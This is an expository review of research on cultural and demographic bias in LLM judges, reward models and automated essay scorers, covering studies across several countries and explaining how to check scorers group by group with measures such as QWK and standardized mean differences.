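Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that the same judge can follow local ratings closely in one community and poorly in another. The reasons are less clear, because most of the tests used few raters and compared communities that differed in several ways at once.

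### Where a judge's standards come from

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. If that text usually praises creative work for breaking with convention and seldom for suiting an occasion, the model may later give novelty more weight than fit. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of this kind in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*. They asked six models to rate the importance of 26 signs that people use to judge creativity. On average the models accepted 17. They put novelty first and rejected most signs that depend on social context, such as a well-known brand. The models also gave social context little weight when they rated products. When the researchers added a sentence about a product's brand, popularity or reputation, people's creativity ratings rose by 0.18 points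 on average, while the models' ratings hardly moved. Training text is a plausible cause of this difference, but the researchers didn't test it by varying the text.

The list of signs came from Loewenstein and Mueller, whose Chinese participants accepted a broader range than the Americans did. The models did not split by country in the same way, which suggests that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to its model's standards. The Chinese models, ERNIE and DeepSeek, accepted 14 signs each. Among the American models, GPT and Grok accepted 20 each, Claude 12 and Gemini 11.

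Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining from those of preference data by training different models on the same preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). They turned each into a reward model with identical settings and data, then had it score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with the Gemma version, the Llama version ranked words about personal achievement higher and words about relationships lower. The preference data can't have caused this difference because it was the same for both. The original Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way before they were trained to follow instructions, which puts the cause in pretraining.

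The gap narrowed as the researchers added preference data, but it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to bring Llama and Gemma close together. That many pairs did not close the gap with Qwen, a third family of models. So if a team adjusts a reward model with a few thousand local choices, the original model will probably still influence its scores. The experiment, which used one-word answers about values, shows how a difference in standards can survive training. It did not compare national groups, so it can't show which country's standards a judge follows.

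Researchers can isolate the effect of a prompt's wording by changing it while keeping the model and texts fixed. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, did this with short literary texts in Persian. When they paraphrased the instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's new scores correlated with its old ones at only 0.33 for fluency (the number of distinct ideas) and 0.36 for elaboration. DeepSeek-V3's originality scores were steadier, with a correlation of 0.64. If a team translates a judge's instructions for two countries, a difference in scores could come from the translators' choice of words.

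The language of the prompt can also affect scores. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that reward models scored inconsistently across most languages. One built on Qwen was most consistent when prompted in Chinese, while two built on Llama and Gemma tended to be more consistent in English. The researchers suspect that this reflects the mix of languages in pretraining, but comparing finished models can't rule out other differences between them as the cause.

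Naming a culture in the prompt can greatly change how a model behaves. *CuBEs* (2026) scored models from 1 to 10 for behaviours such as political bias, and the most reactive models' scores shifted by more than four points on average as the cultural framing changed. These scores measure how models behaved rather than how they judged, but they are still a reason to test a judge with the exact prompt it will receive in use.

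### Whose opinions reward models favour

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with people who had answered the same survey questions. A reward model gives each possible answer a score *s*, and Elle converted these scores into shares:

share of answer A = exp(*s*(A)) / (sum of exp(*s*) over all the answers)

If a question has two answers and the model gives the first a score one point higher than the second, their shares are 73% and 27%. These shares are close to those of a group in which 70% of people chose the first answer.

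How closely a model matched people overall depended mostly on which model was used. For all PRISM participants together, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The models were more alike in which groups they matched best. When 60 groups in American opinion surveys were ranked by how well each model matched them, the models' rankings correlated at 0.67 on average. The rankings were nearly the same for income groups (0.91) but much less similar for ethnic groups (0.30). The models matched Southerners with less formal education best.

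The seven models' shared ranking suggests a shared cause, which may be similar pretraining text, similar preference data or both. The measure itself could also produce some of this pattern. A model that scores all the answers about equally gets nearly even shares, which will best match the most evenly divided groups, whatever opinions the model has picked up.

*EVALUESTEER* (2025) placed reward models on a map of national values drawn from the World Values Survey and found that they preferred responses with secular values and an emphasis on self-expression. This is hard to reconcile with a special affinity for the American South, one of the country's more religious regions. The two projects used different questions and methods, so neither result should be generalised to all reward models. EVALUESTEER also found that the models gave style more weight than values, with biases related to length,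 confidence and warmth. A judge with these biases could favour writers from places where the preferred style is common, even if the opinions they expressed had no effect on its scores.

Elle gave reward models prompts that described a person from the target group or told the model to answer as one. The prompts had statistically significant but small effects on the models' preferences, and most models matched the group better without them.

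### Three failures that look alike

Suppose local raters give a story a 2 and an LLM judge gives it a 4. The judge may have missed a mistake that any local reader would notice, or it may favour a style that these readers dislike. It may also give high scores to everything from that community. A single pair of scores isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but each can be tested separately.

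| Failure | What the judge does | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a cultural error | Overlooks something that local readers find wrong | Have the judge and local readers mark errors in the same texts |
| Preferring one culture's style | Favours one culture's version when several are equally good | Offer equally good versions and count which ones the judge picks |
| Using the scale differently by culture | Gives one community's work scores that are too high or too low | Compare average scores with local ratings, separately for each community |

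*DiSCo* (2026) gives a definition of an unbiased model that suits the test for style. It offered models everyday scenarios with one plausible option from each of several cultures, and an unbiased model would choose each culture's option equally often (20% of the time with five cultures). It also found that models were harder to steer with a prompt towards the cultures they neglected by default. Equal shares are a sensible target only when the options are equally good and the choice is not for a particular audience, so a judge choosing stories for readers in Seoul should not pick Korean and Brazilian settings equally often.

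### Cultural errors that judges miss

One story in *JuICE* (2026) mentions jasmine among the pleasant smells of an Indonesian city, but Indonesian readers associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies. Fact-checking wouldn't catch this mismatch, because the sentence contains no false statement.

JuICE collected 1,050 language model responses to everyday requests, such as writing a story or giving advice, for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two local people and two language models independently marked the cultural and linguistic errors in each response. An error stayed in the dataset only if the local people who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 errors.

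The researchers then asked ten LLM judges to find the errors. Precision is the share of a judge's marked passages that were real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that it found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a precision of 0.46, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.51. Claude Opus 4.7 was right more often when it marked a passage (a precision of 0.55) but found fewer of the errors (a recall of 0.36). Among the six best judges, recall ranged from 0.36 to 0.72 for language mistakes, but only from 0.19 to 0.31 for what the researchers call cultural missingness, where a response leaves out context that local readers consider essential.

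No judge's recall exceeded 0.48 on the errors that people had found themselves. This may be better than it sounds, because people missed errors too. They marked an average of 2.26 errors per response, but the final dataset has about seven. The two models that helped to build it therefore found many errors that people only confirmed afterwards. The fairest comparison for a judge's score of 0.51 would be the score of another local reader doing the same task.

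JuICE also can't show which of the four countries the judges know best. Subtle cultural or social errors made up 70% of the errors people found in the American responses but only 36% in the Bengali ones, where simple language mistakes were more common. So a judge could know American culture better than Bengali culture and still find a smaller share of the American errors.

### Five African communities

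Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, tested whether LLM judges could replace local raters in five communities: the Luo and Kikuyu of Kenya, the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the AmaXhosa of South Africa and the Xichangana community of Mozambique. Language models wrote about 40 illustrated stories for each community about managing diabetes in daily life. Nineteen local people and five LLM judges scored how well each story fitted its community, from 0 to 100. Some stories contained glaring errors, such as one for AmaXhosa readers that treated *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, as a food.

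The ICC in the table measures absolute agreement between single raters. The next column estimates the highest correlation to expect from even a perfect judge.

| Community | Local raters | ICC | Highest expected correlation | Five judges' correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Luo | 6 | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
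| AmaXhosa | 2 | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.26 to 0.40 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.39 to 0.51 |

Low agreement among human raters adds random error to their average score, which limits how closely an LLM judge can correlate with it, as it does for a trained scorer. For Xichangana, averaging four raters gives a reliability of 4 × 0.33 / (1 + 3 × 0.33) = 0.66, which limits the correlation to √0.66 = 0.81. This limit is slightly too strict because absolute agreement also counts differences in severity, which don't lower a correlation when every rater scores every story.

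The judges fell well short of 0.81 for Xichangana, so disagreement among the raters explains only part of their poor result. Disagreement explains even less of the result for AmaXhosa, because individual raters agreed with each other about as well as Luo raters did, yet the judges' correlations were less than half as high as for Luo.

None of the AmaXhosa correlations were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running 25 tests. With 40 stories, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant after this correction, so the judges' scores may still have been related to the ratings. The highest AmaXhosa correlation, 0.40, has an unadjusted 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.63. The same judge's correlation for Luo, 0.87, has an interval from 0.77 to 0.93. The judge clearly did worse for AmaXhosa, but how much worse is uncertain.

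Xichangana raters had a low ICC partly because they gave nearly every story a low score. Their scores averaged 24.5, and the stories' averages had a standard deviation of only 4.5 points. An ICC compares the variation between stories with the disagreement between raters, so it falls when the stories are all about equally bad, even if the raters are careful. The language model judges gave the same stories scores in the 60s, 35 to 45 points above the raters' average.

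That gap looks like a difference in how judges use the scale, but missed errors could have caused it. The Xichangana stories were in Portuguese, and one rater complained that their grammar was typical of Brazil rather than Mozambique. A judge that accepted Brazilian Portuguese as correct would have consistently overrated the stories. Because the judges gave only overall scores, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, no single correction would work for every community. GPT-5.5 scored Xichangana stories far too high and Kikuyu stories about 15 points too low, so subtracting points from all its scores would reduce the first error but worsen the second.

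### Generous judges and apparent preferences

In *DIWALI*, Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) had seven language models adapt American maths problems for India. One model turned Billy, who sells DVDs on Tuesday, into Rohan, who sells CDs on Diwali. Five raters from different parts of India scored the cultural relevance of a sample of these problems from 0 to 5. The raters' averages for the seven models ranged from 0.75 to 2.68, while two LLM judges gave averages between 2.71 and 3.56.

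The five raters agreed with one another only modestly, but all of them gave every model a lower average than either judge did, so one harsh rater can't explain the gap. The averages from the judge built on Mistral 7B differed by only 0.18 points between the best and worst models, compared with 1.93 for the human raters. However, Sahoo and colleagues had no raters from another country. Their judges may have been just as generous to everyone, which would be a problem with the scale but not a cultural bias.

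Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, compared American and Chinese judgments of the same images. They generated 626 images of food, people and buildings, half American and half Chinese, and paired each with a question about its appeal or suitability. Convenience-store food, for example, suggests low quality to many Americans but fresh, reliable meals to many people in China. Five American and five Chinese annotators answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The annotators in each panel were consistent with one another, but the two panels' average ratings correlated at −0.12.

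Six LLM judges, half of them American, differed from the American panel by 1.37 points on average and from the Chinese panel by 1.03. The smaller gap with the Chinese panel could come from the judges' reluctance to give low scores rather than a preference for Chinese standards. They gave a 1 or 2 in only 6% to 16% of cases. If Americans rate an image 2 and Chinese people rate it 4, a judge that gives everything 3.5 is 1.5 points from the Americans and 0.5 from the Chinese, without preferring either standard. Lee and colleagues deliberately included many items that divided the panels, and the Chinese panel was often the more generous one about Chinese images. With a different selection of items, the same judge could be closer to the American panel.

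The researchers argue that a real preference remains after allowing for this. When they prompted the judges to adopt an American persona, five of the six still scored Chinese images more like the Chinese panel did. But even with the persona, the judges gave a 1 or 2 at most 27% of the time on items that the American panel rated 2 or lower. This reluctance to give low scores could explain much of the remaining lean toward the Chinese panel's scores.

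By another of their measures, however, the judges leaned very slightly towards the American view. They rated American images 0.16 points higher than Chinese ones, while the American panel rated them 2.20 points higher and the Chinese panel 0.85 points lower. Scoring all images generously would not affect these differences, and using a narrow range of scores would shrink them but not reverse them. Asking the judges and both panels to choose between paired images would give a clearer answer.

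In this experiment, switching the prompt between English and Chinese changed the judges' correlations with people only slightly, by less than 0.06. The developer's country also had a small effect, changing the gap between a judge's errors against the two panels by about 0.10 points. Because a developer's country affects both the pretraining text and the people who supply preferences, this comparison can't separate their effects.

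### Judging creativity in Persian

Modarres and colleagues provide the most direct test of creativity judgements outside English. Five Persian speakers rated 200 texts, many of them a single sentence, on six qualities using a scale of 1 to 3. People wrote half of the texts, and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. Seven LLM judges rated the texts on the same qualities. The table gives the judges' average correlations for the human-written texts.

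| Quality | Reliability of five raters' average | Highest expected correlation | Judges' average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Creativity overall | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Emotion | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Attractiveness | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.07 |

The human ratings were unreliable, which limits every result in the table. But the ratings of originality and attractiveness were equally unreliable, and the judges agreed with the raters far more on originality. Their scores evidently reflected some of what the raters found unexpected but almost nothing of what they found beautiful. For texts by GPT-3.5, the correlation for overall creativity fell from 0.34 to 0.20, so a judge that is tolerable for human writing may be less useful for comparing language models.

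Poetic sentences may be harder to judge in any language, so these results don't show that Persian was the problem. Lyu and colleagues found a higher correlation, 0.50, between six models' average scores and human creativity ratings of 1,103 ideas, but those were practical ideas about work and saving water. Showing a cultural gap would require similar texts in another language, with equally reliable ratings from readers of that language.

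### Small panels and newer models

All of these panels were small, which weakens some findings more than others. The two AmaXhosa raters may have shared unusual tastes, and another pair might have agreed better with the judges. Small panel size is less likely to explain the Xichangana gap. Even if individuals' severity varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, averages of four randomly chosen people would have a standard deviation of only 7.5, far less than the gap of at least 35. However, Ochieng and colleagues recruited raters through referrals and local networks rather than at random, and the raters discussed practice stories together beforehand, so they may have been more alike than their community is. Lee and colleagues chose annotators who knew both cultures well, which probably made the two panels more similar than typical Americans and Chinese people would be.

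The other common objection is that newer models will do better. The DIWALI judges had 7 and 8 billion parameters, which was small even when the researchers tested them, and Elle gathered most of her data in 2024. Companies have since released stronger models than any in these studies. JuICE gives the objection some support, since the larger GPT, Claude and Gemini models each had a higher F1 than the smaller ones from the same company. GPT-5.5 reached 0.50, for example, while GPT-5.4 mini reached 0.29. But the larger Claude and Gemini models did better only because they raised fewer false alarms, and they found slightly fewer errors than the smaller ones.

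More capable models weren't always better or less biased judges. In the African study, the smallest judge, Qwen-3.5-9B, had the highest correlation for AmaXhosa, 0.40, compared with 0.28 for GPT-5.5, though 40 stories are too few to rank them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined 27 models and found that a higher score on a standard benchmark doesn't guarantee less social bias. Christian and colleagues found that the difference between Llama and Gemma over "freedom" and "love" generally grew with model size.

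Newer models will probably improve most at noticing cultural errors, because that depends largely on knowledge a model can learn, such as jasmine's association with funerals in Indonesia. More knowledge won't settle whether convenience-store food deserves a 2 or a 4, since the American and Chinese panels both understood what they were rating and still disagreed. A developer who switches to a new judge can run it on the same texts and compare its scores with the ratings already collected, at little cost.

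## Comparing machine and human scores group by group

A scoring model or LLM judge can agree well with people overall and still score one group's work too low. To detect this, researchers compare its scores with human scores separately for each group. Testing organisations have done this with essays since the 1990s, so most of the evidence comes from essays rather than creativity tests.

### How to run the check

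The groups should reflect whatever might bias the scorer, such as first language, country or schooling, and the researcher should choose them before looking at any scores. Broad categories can hide differences between the groups they combine. The Educational Testing Service runs the GRE, an American admission test for graduate schools, and has its own essay-scoring program, e-rater. In *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans*, Ramineni, Williamson and Weng compared e-rater with human raters on GRE essays about a general issue. On a six-point scale, e-rater's average score for writers in mainland China was 0.45 points higher than the human average. Its averages for Japan, Korea and Taiwan were within 0.03 points of the human ones. Combining all four would have given "East Asia" a gap of about 0.30, which is too small for mainland China and too large for the other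 three.

Each group needs a random sample of responses that the scorer wasn't trained on. People rate these without seeing the machine's score or the writer's name. At least some responses should get two independent human ratings, to show how well people agree about that group's work. Ordinary test records may not provide suitable pairs of ratings. After ETS started using e-rater on the GRE in 2007, only essays on which e-rater and the first human rater disagreed had two human scores, so Ramineni's team had to check e-rater against single ratings.

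The researcher then measures agreement within each group, usually with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between machine and human scores) / (average squared difference if the same scores were paired at random)

A quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. QWK weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so one error of two points counts as much as four errors of one point.

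Next comes the gap between the averages, expressed as a standardized mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average machine score − average human score) / standard deviation of the human scores

In this invented example, the standard deviation is 0.80 for both machine and human scores, and the two correlate at 0.80 within each group.

| | Human average | Machine average | SMD | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
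| Group A | 3.20 | 3.25 | +0.06 | 0.80 |
| Group B | 3.10 | 2.90 | −0.25 | 0.78 |

Many testing programmes use limits that Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed in 2012. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) describe these limits in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. QWK should be at least 0.70 and less than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters, and the SMD should be under 0.15 in either direction. For individual groups, Ramineni's team calls only differences of up to 0.10 very small. Group A's SMD is within both limits and group B's is well outside them, but QWK barely differs between the groups, so a developer who reported only agreement would have missed the problem.

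If the scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark is 3, 55% of group B would pass with human scores and 45% with machine scores. For group A, 60% would pass with human scores and 62% with machine scores.

SMD and QWK values are not always comparable across studies or groups. Some researchers calculate the SMD by dividing the difference in means by a standard deviation that pools human and machine scores. Ramineni's team reports an SMD of 0.68 for the Chinese essays, but dividing by the human standard deviation alone would give 0.78. QWK, like an ICC, falls when a group's scores vary little. If a third group's scores had a standard deviation of 0.50 and the machine's errors were as large as for group A, its QWK would be 0.49. Researchers should therefore also compare the average size of the errors.

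### Comparing responses with the same human score

A gap between a group's average machine and human scores can arise even when the machine applies the same rule to everyone. Many automated scorers give too few very high and very low scores, which lowers the average most for the group that does best. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani found a small example of this across question types in *E-rater Performance on GRE Essay Variants*. They had set e-rater's overall average for one kind of essay equal to the human average, 2.95. On the version of the question where human raters gave the highest scores, averaging 3.10, e-rater still averaged 2.95.

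The solution is to compare the groups' machine scores among responses with the same human score. If the machine gives responses with a human score of 3 an average of 3.0 in group A and 2.8 in group B, a general tendency to give few high scores can't explain the difference. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) describes how test developers came to prefer this kind of comparison, between test takers of equal ability, for detecting bias in individual questions.

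Matching on human scores has a flaw of its own, because those scores contain error. Someone from a high-scoring group who gets a 3 is more likely to have been unlucky with the rater than someone from a low-scoring group. If the human scores have a reliability of *R*, the best estimate of what a large panel would give is

expected panel score = *R* × human score + (1 − *R*) × group average

Suppose *R* is 0.70, one group averages 3.6 and another averages 3.0. Responses with a human score of 3 would then have an average true score of about 3.18 in the stronger group and 3.00 in the weaker one, so a perfectly accurate machine would appear to favour the stronger group by 0.18 points. Collecting more ratings per response shrinks this false gap. Groups A and B have such similar averages that this effect could explain only 0.03 points of the difference between them.

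### How many responses each group needs

When machine and human scores are equally spread and correlate at *r*, the standard error of the SMD is roughly

standard error = √(2 × (1 − *r*)) / √*n*

where *n* is the number of responses from different people. With 50 responses from group B and *r* at 0.80, the 95% confidence interval for its SMD of −0.25 runs from −0.43 to −0.07, so the true gap could be within the limits. With 200 responses it runs from −0.34 to −0.16, and the researcher can be fairly sure that the scorer fails.

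Showing that a scorer passes takes more data. With 200 responses, group A's interval runs from −0.03 to 0.15, which includes values above 0.10. It would take about 1,100 responses for the whole interval to fall below 0.10. A finding of "no significant difference" in a small group often reflects only the small sample size. Testing many groups creates the opposite problem because, at a 95% confidence level, about one group in 20 will look unfairly treated by chance.

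### The e-rater record

Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) summarise their 2012 study in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*. They sampled about 3,000 GRE essays on general issues and another 3,000 that analysed an argument. On the issue essays, in every American gender and ethnic group, e-rater's scores correlated more closely with a human rater's scores than a second human rater's did. The average human and machine scores were also close for most groups, except notably mainland China, where e-rater averaged 3.74 and human raters averaged 3.29.

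Ramineni's team found the same exception in a much larger sample. These are some of its results for issue essays, with a positive difference meaning that e-rater scored higher:

| Group | Essays | Human average | e-rater average | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| Tested in India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Tested in Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
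| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |

Mandarin can't be the whole explanation, because people in Taiwan also speak it. Bridgeman and colleagues suspected coaching schools in mainland China, which encourage students to memorise long passages of correct but generic English. Human raters take marks off for irrelevant text, but e-rater couldn't recognise it. Memorised passages are harder to fit into an analysis of a particular argument, and the Chinese gap was smaller on those essays. The argument essays also showed a gap in the other direction for African American writers, who averaged about 3.3 from human raters and 3.1 from e-rater, and a check on only one type of question could have missed this.

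The features e-rater measured fit this explanation. Chinese test takers' issue essays were longer than average and had more language errors, but they scored higher for organisation and vocabulary. Experts then rescored 403 essays by writers from China and Taiwan and by African American writers, chosen because e-rater's scores differed most from the first raters' scores. The experts' comments suggested that e-rater penalised language errors too little, gave too much credit for length and sometimes gave too little for content. Such extreme cases can help identify causes, but they can't show how common each cause is.

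Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, also considered whether the human scores were at fault. Human raters seemed to follow rules under which one serious weakness might limit the whole score, while e-rater added up weighted features. The structure of the scale also strongly influenced the human raters. A gap therefore shows that the two scores disagree, but telling which is right requires further evidence. These gaps did not directly affect GRE scores, because ETS used e-rater only to flag essays for another human reading.

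### Language models as essay graders

FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* describes a study in which ETS researchers Mo Zhang and Matt Johnson had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 8 to 12. They gave it the human raters' scoring guide but no scored examples. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8 and the human raters' averaged 3.7. The gap was 1.1 points for Asian American pupils (3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the human raters) and about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic pupils.

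Zhang and Johnson considered the extra penalty small but too large to ignore. It may not depend on ethnicity, because Asian American pupils wrote the highest-scoring essays and GPT-4o rarely gave top marks. It awarded three 6s, while human raters awarded 732. Suppose GPT-4o gave 2.8 to an essay with a human score of 3.7 and added two-thirds of a point for every further human point, whoever the writer was. Essays with a human score of 4.3 would then get 3.2, which is the Asian American average. Finding out whether any penalty remained would require comparing pupils with the same human score, which the published averages don't allow.

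The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* also found that ChatGPT bunched its scores near the middle. It reports a moderate difference between Black and Asian or Pacific Islander pupils, with Black pupils scoring lower, and no meaningful difference for English learners. The difference between the two groups is compatible with the ETS result, in which Asian American pupils lost the most points relative to the human scores but still had the highest average from GPT-4o.

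*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) reports the largest recent test with second-language writers. Gayed trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on 480 scored essays. He then used it to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. ETS has published only whether each essay's human score was low, medium or high, so Gayed compared the model's scores for the language groups within each of those bands.

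| First language | Model's score relative to others in the same band, in standard deviations | Human "medium" essays that the model also put in medium | Human "high" essays that the model also put in high |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 64% | 86% |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 84% | 75% |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 89% | 58% |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 92% | 52% |

Under the model's scoring, nearly half of the Japanese writers whose essays people rated high would drop to medium, compared with one in seven of the German writers. In the medium band, the model was more accurate for Japanese writers because it scored many German essays above medium. Overall agreement between the model and people was almost the same for the two languages, at 79% and 77%, so the overall figures don't show either difference.

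Across the languages, writers from European backgrounds scored 0.33 points above East Asian ones within the medium band. Gayed ruled out the number of training essays in each language as an explanation, because Korean and Spanish had almost equal numbers but shifted in opposite directions. He couldn't rule out real differences in quality. The medium band covers human scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and the European writers, who did better overall, probably wrote more of the essays near its top. If each region's scores follow a bell curve, this would account for roughly 0.1 points of the gap. If the human scores also have a reliability of 0.80, rating error could raise the explained part to nearly 0.2 points, leaving almost half of the gap unexplained. ETS holds the individual human scores, which would settle the question.

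Some of Gayed's groups also have very few essays in a band. The model agreed with only 20% of the "low" ratings for German writers, but that is 3 of 15 essays, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 45%.

Gayed notes that Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) also found a version of GPT-3.5 most lenient towards German writers, with an SMD of +0.29. The same result from two different models suggests that something in German speakers' English raises machine scores. However, both studies used the same human ratings, so both models would also appear lenient if ETS's raters had been slightly harsh on German writers.

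Other results are more reassuring. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners* compared the gap between English learners and other pupils in human and machine scores. The machine didn't distort the gap on questions with about 1,000 or 30,000 answers from English learners, but there were possible problems on questions with about 200. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) checked accuracy, average difference and difference at the same human score for a French exam. It found no gender bias and, among essays on which human raters agreed weakly, only small biases by task or language. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) tested eight language models and found mostly small differences in error by race and age, though these reached 5% for some types of essay.

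One result suggests that language models may respond to signs of who the writer is. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025), a model scored essays and also guessed whether each writer was a native English speaker. When it guessed correctly, its scoring errors were larger for non-native writers than for native ones. But essays with obvious second-language mistakes are easier to identify and may also be harder to score, which could explain the larger errors. Telling the model the writer's first language for a random half of the essays would separate the two explanations.

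The direction of a gap can also depend on the scoring model. GPT-4o took more points from Asian American pupils, but FutureEd describes a 2021 scorer, based on the earlier language model BERT, that gave Asian Americans higher marks than human raters did. *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage* (2021) found that different scoring models had different biases by gender, race and socioeconomic status.

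### When the human scores are unfair

All of these comparisons treat the human score as correct, so a machine that shares the raters' bias can pass while a fair one fails. Suppose two groups write equally good stories that deserve an average of 3.5, but the raters dislike one group's dialect and give its stories 3.1. A machine that copies the raters also gives them 3.1, so its SMD is zero and it passes every step. A machine that gave the stories 3.5 would have an SMD of +0.50 and fail badly.

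*Self-Reflection Protects Behavior from Volatile Beliefs Linked to Paranoia* reports that GPT-4's scores for people's short written reflections on their own thinking differed by race. Two human raters' average scores also differed by race, so the researchers thought the cause might be the sample rather than the model. The length of the reflections varied by race too, which is equally consistent with a real difference between the groups and with a preference for longer answers shared by GPT-4 and the raters.

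Having raters from several groups score the same responses can expose a bias that only some of them hold. If raters who speak the dialect give the stories 3.5 and other raters give them 3.1, the researcher knows that the reference score depends on who the raters are. This method can't reveal a prejudice that all the raters share, and familiarity with a culture may change scores less than one would hope. Wang (2010), in *Cultural Experience as Rater-Text Interaction*, found no significant difference between the essay scores of American teachers who had worked in China for over a year and those of teachers who had never been there. But the study had only 27 teachers in three groups, so it could have detected only a large difference.

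A criterion from outside the rating process is more independent. For creativity, it might be whether a company adopted an idea or how many readers finished a story. The researcher checks whether people with the same machine score go on to do equally well in each group. The volume containing the Ramineni team's results also summarises such a test of the GRE as a whole. African American and Asian American students got slightly lower graduate grades than their GRE scores predicted, and women got slightly higher ones. But the professors who award the grades may share the raters' prejudices, and rejected applicants have no grades to compare.

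Researchers can also change only the cultural markers in a response, such as names, foods or places, and score both versions. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, recommend a similar test with typing errors, in which ten random typos should hardly change an essay's score but fifty should lower it. In the cultural test, changing "Emily" to "Amina" should not change the score at all. Modest samples are enough because each response is compared with an altered copy of itself. If the score changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 points across stories, 100 stories are enough to estimate the average change to within about 0.06 points.

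This test also works on people, so it is the most direct way to address biased reference scores. Half of the raters score one version and half score the other, and any average difference beyond chance comes from the markers. But the test covers only the markers that the researcher thinks to change, and dialect or story structure is hard to change without also changing the quality. Some changes also really change how original a story is, such as replacing a dragon with a unicorn in a place where dragon stories are common.

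### Definitions of fairness that conflict

Even with perfect reference scores, a scorer can be fair by one definition and unfair by another. In this invented example, two groups submit 100 stories each. In both groups, the machine passes 80% of the stories that deserve to pass and 20% of those that don't.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Stories that deserve to pass | 50 | 20 |
| Deserving stories that the machine passes | 40 | 16 |
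| Undeserving stories that the machine passes | 10 | 16 |
| All stories that the machine passes | 50 | 32 |
| Share of passes that are deserved | 80% | 50% |

A writer with a deserving story has the same chance of passing in either group, which is one reasonable definition of fairness. But an editor who reads the stories that passed will find that half of group D's passes were mistakes, compared with a fifth of group C's. The machine is unfair by the editor's definition, which requires a pass to be equally likely to be correct in both groups. It also passes the two groups at different rates.

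The arithmetic leaves no way out. If *p* is the share of a group's stories that deserve to pass, *t* the machine's pass rate for deserving stories and *f* its pass rate for undeserving ones, then

share of passes that are deserved = (*p* × *t*) / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If two groups have the same *t* and *f* but different *p*, their results can be equal only if the machine never passes an undeserving story. To raise group D's result to 80% without rejecting more of its good stories, the machine would have to pass only 5% of group D's undeserving stories while still passing 20% of group C's.

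The steps of the group check can conflict in the same way. If GPT-4o applied one rule to every pupil, it would treat essays with the same human score alike and still produce a larger average gap for Asian Americans. Adding points to Asian Americans' scores to remove that gap would give different marks to equally good essays.

Which definition matters most should depend on how the scores are used. A psychologist comparing the average creativity of two countries needs the average gap between machine and human scores to be the same in both. A school choosing pupils for an advanced class should care more about whether deserving pupils from each group have the same chance of selection. The Japanese writers in Gayed's study fared worst on that measure.

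### Creativity scorers

Few creativity scorers have been checked even partly in this way. *Validity and Fairness of an Automated Assessment of Creativity* examined a program that scores the music that pupils make by writing code. It found no significant differences by gender, grade or race and concluded that the program was fair. The sample was 53 projects. If these were split evenly between two groups, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference were at least about 0.8 standard deviations, more than three times group B's gap.

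*Pencils to Pixels* (2025) measured the agreement between automated and expert creativity scores separately for drawings by adults, children and image-generating models. The correlation was 0.66 for adults, 0.59 for children and about 0.30 for the models, so the automated scores were clearly a worse guide to experts' opinions of AI drawings. Tutone and colleagues compared human and LLM ratings of stories written by people and by language models. The human raters found significant differences between the two groups of stories on only two of 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration, while the LLM judge found them on all 11.

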